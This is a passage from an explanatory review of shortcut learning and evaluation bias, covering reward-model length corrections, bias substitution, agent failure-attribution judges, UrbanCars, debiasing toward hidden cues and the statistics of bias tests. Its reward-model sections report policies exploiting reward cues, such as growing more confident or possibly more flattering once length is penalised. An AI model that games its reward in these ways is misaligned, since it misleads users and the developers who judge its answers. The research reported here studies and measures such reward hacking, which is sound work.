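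Li and colleagues then trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for one trained with a popular open reward model. Three of the nine benchmarks account for almost 90% of that gain. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every token gave the lowest nine-benchmark average of all the methods, 61.4%. On a separate chat benchmark, answers were shorter with DIR (679 tokens) than with ALBM, another length-correction method (722).

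Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the cue. Their model, CausalRM, splits its representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. An adversarial head discourages the other part from carrying information about people's preferences. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that neither becomes empty.

CausalRM lost 1.7 points in the test with the planted phrase, while the standard reward model lost 11.4. CausalRM also predicted preferences slightly better on clean data, and a policy trained with it solved 74.0% of the mathematical problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with the standard model.

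It isn't clear why the method resists the phrase. The phrase predicts which answer people preferred in the contaminated training data, so the adversarial head should push it out of the part that the score ignores. A likelier reason is a further penalty that limits how much information the scoring part can hold. InfoRM, which uses a similar limit without the split, lost 4.0 points.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

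A reward model usually has several cues available, which tend to be correlated. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that correcting for one can make the policy exploit another. For example, a developer might penalise length and get shorter answers that flatter the user more or sound more certain.

To define reliance, they fit a linear regression of the reward model's scores on features such as length and confidence, using a fixed set of answers called the *audit data*. The standard correction subtracts the length term:

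r′ = r − *g*_length × length,

where *g*_length is the regression coefficient. On the audit data, the new coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others stay the same, so the correction appears to have worked perfectly. But the policy will write different answers, and the coefficients may be different there.

A simple case shows how confidence can rise even though its own coefficient hasn't changed. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and the features are normally distributed in the reference policy's answers. By the exp(r/β) rule, removing the length term then changes the policy's average confidence by

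−Cov(confidence, length) × *g*_length / β,

compared with training on the uncorrected score. With both features in standard deviations, a covariance of −0.3, *g*_length = 0.1 and β = 0.1, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. This happens because the reference policy's longer answers are less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. If the covariance is zero, confidence doesn't change. If it is positive, confidence falls.

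The true quality of the answers can rise or fall for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results by comparing a policy trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original:

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
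| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### What they proved

Their main theorem is that scores on the audit data can't show whether a correction resulted in success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. They construct four cases, one for each result, with the same audit data, reward model, correction and true quality function. Only the reference policy differs. Every score calculated from the audit data is therefore identical in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in that data.

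This is plausible given the formula above, because the covariance comes from the reference policy's answers and the audit data may not reflect it. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

A second theorem is that measuring true quality and all the irrelevant features in both trained policies' answers is enough to tell the results apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, developers have only imperfect measures of quality, and a feature nobody thought to measure can still change.

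### What they measured

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with an existing reward model and subtracted λ/100 points for each token. They trained four policies at each of three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8:

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
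| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the shift. There was no statistically significant change in how often the model gave in to the user. The experiment therefore supports substitution towards confidence but not towards flattery.

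The 15-point fall in accuracy is much more striking than the 0.04 rise in confidence, and one need not have caused the other, since shorter answers leave less room for both caveats and reasoning. The penalty was a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much this reward model favoured length, so part of the damage may come from overcorrection. Other models and milder penalties might give different results.

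Some evidence from another setting links flattery to shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour such answers, but this is a correlation, not a measured effect of training.

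They also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models ended up with a negative correlation, which in three cases was stronger than the original. With best-of-N selection, the quality of the chosen chat answers fell for two models and rose for two others.

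They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, counting their own re-tests. Twelve others reported that trained or selected answers improved, but didn't track enough other features. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the 30 corrections failed. Li and colleagues' benchmark scores and answer lengths for DIR have the same gap, since neither would reveal a rise in confidence.

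Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, through either best-of-N or actual training. They also recommend reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

### Judges that look for the faulty step

Developers also use language models to judge *agents*, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. When an agent fails, the judge reads the record of the run and names the step that caused the failure. Benchmarks for these judges can also have dataset bias, and the cue may be where the labelled step falls in the run.

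Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always attributes an agent's failure to the last step of its run. The agents served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of runs where most agents had given up, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time without using the runs' content. GPT-4o did worse than the rule on all three sets.

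The reason is how the labels were assigned. Replaying a run can show whether some action made the customer's goal unreachable. In one collection of 596 failures, only 66 had such an action. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, so by convention the label marked the point where it gave up, usually the end of the run. On failures where replay could confirm the step, the best position rule did little better than chance.

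A judge may fail on such a benchmark because it applies a different convention for which step is to blame. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy was 41% on one set and 5% on another. When Naagarajan and Streif told it the benchmark's convention, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, still below that of the last-step rule.

They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from a judge's score. To avoid overestimating the rule's accuracy, they choose it on half of the runs and score it on the other half. Some judges still do well by this measure. On one part of Who&When, another benchmark, always naming the first step is correct 16% of the time, while the accuracy of published methods ranges from 13% to 52%.

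### Moving the cue without moving the error

The success of a rule based on position doesn't show that a judge uses position, just as the score of a model given only part of the input doesn't show how a model given the full input answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested the judges directly, using 311 runs of a text-game agent from the benchmark Who&When Pro. The benchmark's makers had created each failure by inserting an instruction that caused an error at one step.

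Position did not help locate the error in these runs, but the procedure left another cue. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of the 311 runs, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

To see whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao had another language model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps. The error stayed where it was, but the reasoning now continued to step 30, the end of the run. These are the changes in accuracy:

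| Judge | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | −4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels (two runs) | −35.7 and −30.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels (two runs) | −97.7 and −99.0 points |

The fine-tuned judges had scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original runs, so they would have looked far better than GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. To control for the added text, Xu and Gao used a simple classifier that processes each step separately and can't detect where the reasoning stops. It lost 9.0 points, so the added text explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' loss.

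They also counted how often a judge that had named the old stopping point switched to the new one. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 never switched in 361 such cases. The fine-tuned judges switched in at most 8.4% of cases, even though their accuracy collapsed. Their wrong answers named various steps after the error, mostly towards the end. Counting only the switches would have missed most of this reliance, so accuracy after the edit matters too.

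The results come from one agent and one way of inserting errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 apparently didn't rely on the stopping point, but they may use other cues. The classifier that reads one step at a time found the error in all 311 original runs, either because the mistake is explicit in the faulty steps or because the inserted instruction affected their wording. Rewording those steps barely changed the two judges' accuracy.

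Inserted errors also seem easier to spot from wording in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes them with errors agents made on their own. A classifier that reads only the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. It was right on 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48% and 55%. A developer who wants to debug real failures should therefore check accuracy on the natural errors separately.

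## What does a passed test leave unsettled?

Passing a targeted test shows that a model's answers don't depend much on one cue in the kind of examples the test contains. The model may still rely on the same cue in other kinds of examples. For example, training BERT on HANS-like pairs fixed its failures on HANS but hardly helped with long sentences from another team's dataset.

The model may also rely on a cue that nobody has thought of. A targeted test can't detect such a cue, because someone has to name it before building the test. Partial-input tests don't need a named cue, but Feng and colleagues showed that they miss any cue that depends on both parts of the input.

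### Two cues in one photo

Waterbirds has a single planted cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced *UrbanCars*, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the label 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

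Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, and the two vary independently, so both agree in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images. Exactly one cue conflicts with the label in 9.5%, and both conflict in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of every combination.

A normally trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.6%, weighted by the training shares. Its accuracy was 82.3% when only the background conflicted with the label, 86.4% when only the object did, and 28.4% when both did.

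A tester who suspected only the background would probably have left the usual object beside each car. The 15-point drop would then have suggested moderate reliance on the background, because the model could still use the object to get the right answer.

### Correcting for one cue at a time

Li and colleagues then tried several remedies, using labels for the background, the object or both. They report drops from each model's average accuracy, which this table converts into accuracies:

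| Training | Cue labels used | Average | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
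| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Subsampling with background labels succeeded completely on a test of the background alone, but accuracy with a conflicting object fell from 86% to 56%. Subsampling had made the background useless as a cue, and the object, which still agreed with the label in about 95% of the remaining images, was the only easy cue left.

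Correcting for one cue raised accuracy on the images where both cues conflict, but it also increased reliance on the other cue. A tester who looked only at those images would have seen the gain and missed the increased reliance.

Labels for both cues helped much more, but someone has to identify both cues first. Dividing the data by both cues also makes the groups very small. Subsampling all eight groups to the same size keeps only 1% of the training images, which probably explains why average accuracy fell to 71%.

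Methods that infer the groups from a first model's mistakes had the same problem. JTT increased the drop for a conflicting object from 11.2 to 13.3 points when the first model trained for one pass through the data, and the drop for a conflicting background from 15.3 to 23.3 points when it trained for two. An ordinary network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61% after one pass, but matched each in about 71% after two. So the mistakes reveal different cues depending on when the first model stops training.

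Li and colleagues also propose a remedy, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image and learns how to combine the layers. It reached 90.8% accuracy when both cues conflicted with the label. It doesn't need a cue label for each image, but the developer has to know what kinds of cue to alter.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Researchers overlooked a cue in ImageNet for years. Many training photos in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. None of the carton photos in the validation set have one. A ResNet-50 got 48% of these validation photos right, compared with 76% over all classes.

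Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP models, which are trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Training on far more images therefore hadn't stopped models from relying on the watermark.

The 26.7-point drop in overall accuracy overstates how much the ResNet-50 relied on the watermark as a sign of a carton. The average probability the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Much of the remaining loss probably came from the watermark covering part of the object.

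The researchers also report that remedies for one ImageNet cue strengthened others, but the evidence is much weaker than for UrbanCars. For example, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points originally and by 36 points when the model was trained on images with altered textures. ImageNet has 50 validation photos per class, so the 6-point difference is three photos.

### Debiasing towards a hidden cue

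Debiasing can have the same effect in text. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks, each with two planted cues. They debiased BERT models against one cue and left the other hidden, to represent a cue the developer doesn't know about.

In one task, the model had to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". For the targeted cue, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some synonym pairs and with "love" in some antonym pairs. For the hidden cue, they began both sentences with a phrase such as "What we think", using the same phrase for synonyms and different phrases for antonyms.

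They measured how often a model's answer matched the one a cue suggests. A model that doesn't use the cue should match it about 50% of the time. Before debiasing, the models matched the targeted cue 85% to 99% of the time. Product of experts and reweighting brought this down to between 47% and 50%. These are the results for the hidden cue:

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
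|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare two sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonym or antonym | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

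Debiasing by reweighting or product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Confidence regularisation, which trains a model to be less certain on biased examples, increased it in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, so Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing consistently increased reliance does not hold for that method.

Another of their experiments left out the hidden cue. Debiasing again almost eliminated reliance on the targeted cue, but on the divisibility and common-sense tasks the models still got only about 50% right on unbiased data. A model that guesses at random doesn't rely on any cue, so it would pass every test of reliance. Testers therefore need to report accuracy too.

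The cues were artificial, so the experiment shows that reliance can move to a hidden cue but not how often it does in real data. Lamparth and colleagues describe a related problem, reward bias substitution.

### Do explanations reveal an unsuspected cue?

A developer without a particular suspicion might hope to find the cue in an explanation of the model's decisions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

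- *Feature attribution* produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced an answer.
- *Concept activation* measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes.
- *Training point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

The researchers planted a cue in one class of training images. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photos of dogs. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as biased if it then put more than 85% of those images in the cue's class, and as clean if it put fewer than 10% there.

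When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the biased models' heat maps mostly highlighted it. These maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the clean models' maps also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user who saw the tag highlighted couldn't be sure the model relied on it. Neither heat maps nor concept activation reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

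Adebayo and colleagues represented a user who doesn't suspect the tag by examining explanations of images without it. This is a little pessimistic, because someone who looks through ordinary training images may come across the tag. For example, heat maps of a ResNet-50 highlight the watermark on ImageNet's carton images.

They also showed dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use. Among those not warned about possible cues, the median rating for a biased classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 with concept activation and 3 with the other two kinds. Concept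 activation tests concepts that the user names, so it isn't surprising that a warning made it more useful.

A single summary of many heat maps can also hide cues that affect only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) group images by where a model appears to use a shortcut, and report that one dataset can contain several distinct patterns. But the user must still name an attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds. The method then compares the model's heat maps with those of a second model trained to predict that attribute and a third trained on data balanced for it.

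### An agent that tests its own suspicions

Some recent systems generate their own hypotheses about which cues a model relies on. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that does this for image models. It proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the model's scores. When it has settled on a description, it generates new images that should score high and others that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't clearly differ, it runs more experiments.

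To test SAIA, the researchers simulated 130 biased object detectors, each of which gave lower scores when a chosen attribute was missing. One example is a bird detector that gives low scores unless the bird is on a beach. They measured how well SAIA's descriptions predicted each model's scores on 20 new images. They also had GPT-4 judge whether SAIA's descriptions or those of other methods were closer to the truth. For strongly biased models, GPT-4 chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

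All 130 models were biased, so this benchmark can't show how often SAIA would report a cue that a model doesn't use.

SAIA also had trouble with multiple cues. Li and colleagues built five models that gave a high score only when two attributes appeared together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of them. In another five models, either attribute was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped looking after finding the first. The UrbanCars network was more like the second group, since it was usually right if at least one cue pointed to the right answer. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer language models may do better.

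### Searching for patterns in text

*UNMASK* shows a language model training examples without their labels. The language model proposes patterns and writes a short program for each one that checks whether a text contains it. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. Statistical checks and a ranking then narrowed these to ten, which the system tested on BERT and RoBERTa.

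The ten included word overlap, negation and a long hypothesis, all of which researchers already knew about. Rediscovering them is a useful check of the method, but the language model's training data may have included descriptions of MNLI's biases. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would find an unknown cue in a new dataset.

In the CivilComments toxic-comment data, six of the ten selected patterns contained words for identity groups. Together they covered six of the eight human-labelled groups, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words found only insults.

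Another selected pattern consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had the largest effect on both classifiers. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. So although *UNMASK* can provide evidence that a model uses a pattern, a person still has to decide whether the pattern is a bias.

As a control, the researchers ran the system on two sets of film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" predict the label for a good reason. None of the 13 patterns it tested with edits had a significant effect. This suggests the system can reject legitimate features, although it failed to reject the insults.

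*UNMASK* can only find cues that a short program can express, so it would miss a topic or a writing style. In one part of RewardBench2, a set of preference data, none of the method's 95 candidate cues was significant. The researchers acknowledge that there may have been no pattern to find, or that their programs may have been unable to express it, and a tester who finds nothing always faces the same uncertainty.

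### Naming the sounds behind a decision

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, tried to identify planted background sounds from audio classifiers' decisions. Their pipeline masks short stretches of a recording to find which ones influence the classifier, then silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains. For each model, a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a list of five concepts per class, and the pipeline keeps a concept if it appears in the lists for at least three of the six models.

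The classifiers had learned four of the five planted shortcuts. The pipeline identified three of them, reporting laughter as the shortcut for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it reported only "continuous sound". One of the six audio-language models identified the wind, but the agreement rule discarded its answer.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring could hardly have revealed any. For a classifier without a learned shortcut, they counted the result as a success if the list of concepts included the right class, whatever else was on it. The list for applause without laughter also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Some of these may be real cues that nobody planted. Crowd sounds were in 21 of the 30 applause clips. A person checking the list would have to test each concept.

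### How much can 100 conflicting examples show?

Even a test of the right cue can miss a moderate reliance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 92% on aligned examples and 87% on conflicting ones, a gap of 5 points. The tester has 900 aligned and 100 conflicting examples. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 900 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.035.

A 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the measured gap. It will usually include zero, so the tester will detect the gap only about one time in three.

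Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 conflicting examples, so adding more aligned ones would barely reduce it. The tester would need about 480 conflicting examples to detect the gap 80% of the time.

A perfect score isn't conclusive either. A model that gets 3% of all such examples wrong would get 100 out of 100 right about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. These calculations apply only to one trained model, and another training run may produce a very different model.

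The audio study had 50 test clips per class. Its classifier for dogs scored 79.1% with a clock in the background and 79.7% without, each give or take 6.6 points. That result rules out a large reliance on the clock, but not a small one.

Combinations of cues are harder to test because they are rarer. In a random sample of 10,000 images with the same proportions as the UrbanCars training set, both cues would conflict with the label in only about 25.

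### Testing many suspicions at once

Someone who tests enough cues will eventually get a false positive by chance. If a model relies on none of 20 cues, and the tester runs an independent test of each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*UNMASK* had to deal with this on a larger scale. It checked each of its 172 MNLI patterns against three labels, for a total of 516 tests. If none of the patterns had been related to a label, about 26 tests would still have fallen below 0.05. The system uses the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which

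*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k* / 516.

It accepts the *k* results up to that point. The *p*-value limit is about 0.0001 when it accepts only one result and about 0.01 when it accepts 100. Under fairly general conditions, this keeps the expected share of accepted results that are false at 5% or less. *UNMASK* also requires each pattern to pass again on data it had set aside.

But stricter thresholds make tests more likely to miss shortcuts that the model relies on. If a model relies on five shortcuts, then even if each test has an 80% chance of detecting its shortcut, the chance of detecting all five is only 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming the tests are independent.

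### When the test enters the training data

A published test can lose its value once its examples enter the training data of later models. Suppose a model has memorised half of the conflicting examples and gets 40% of the others right. It scores 70%, which looks like a large improvement over a model that scores 40% without having seen the test.

Writing new examples from the same templates may not solve this, because the model may have learned the test's format along with its examples. Material newer than the model, such as the Wikipedia text from September 2026 that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, gives better protection. The tester should also change the constructions, not just the words. If the model does much worse on the new examples than on equally difficult published ones, a leak is a likely explanation. Publishing the new examples exposes them to the same risk, so a tester who wants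 to reuse them on later models should keep some private.
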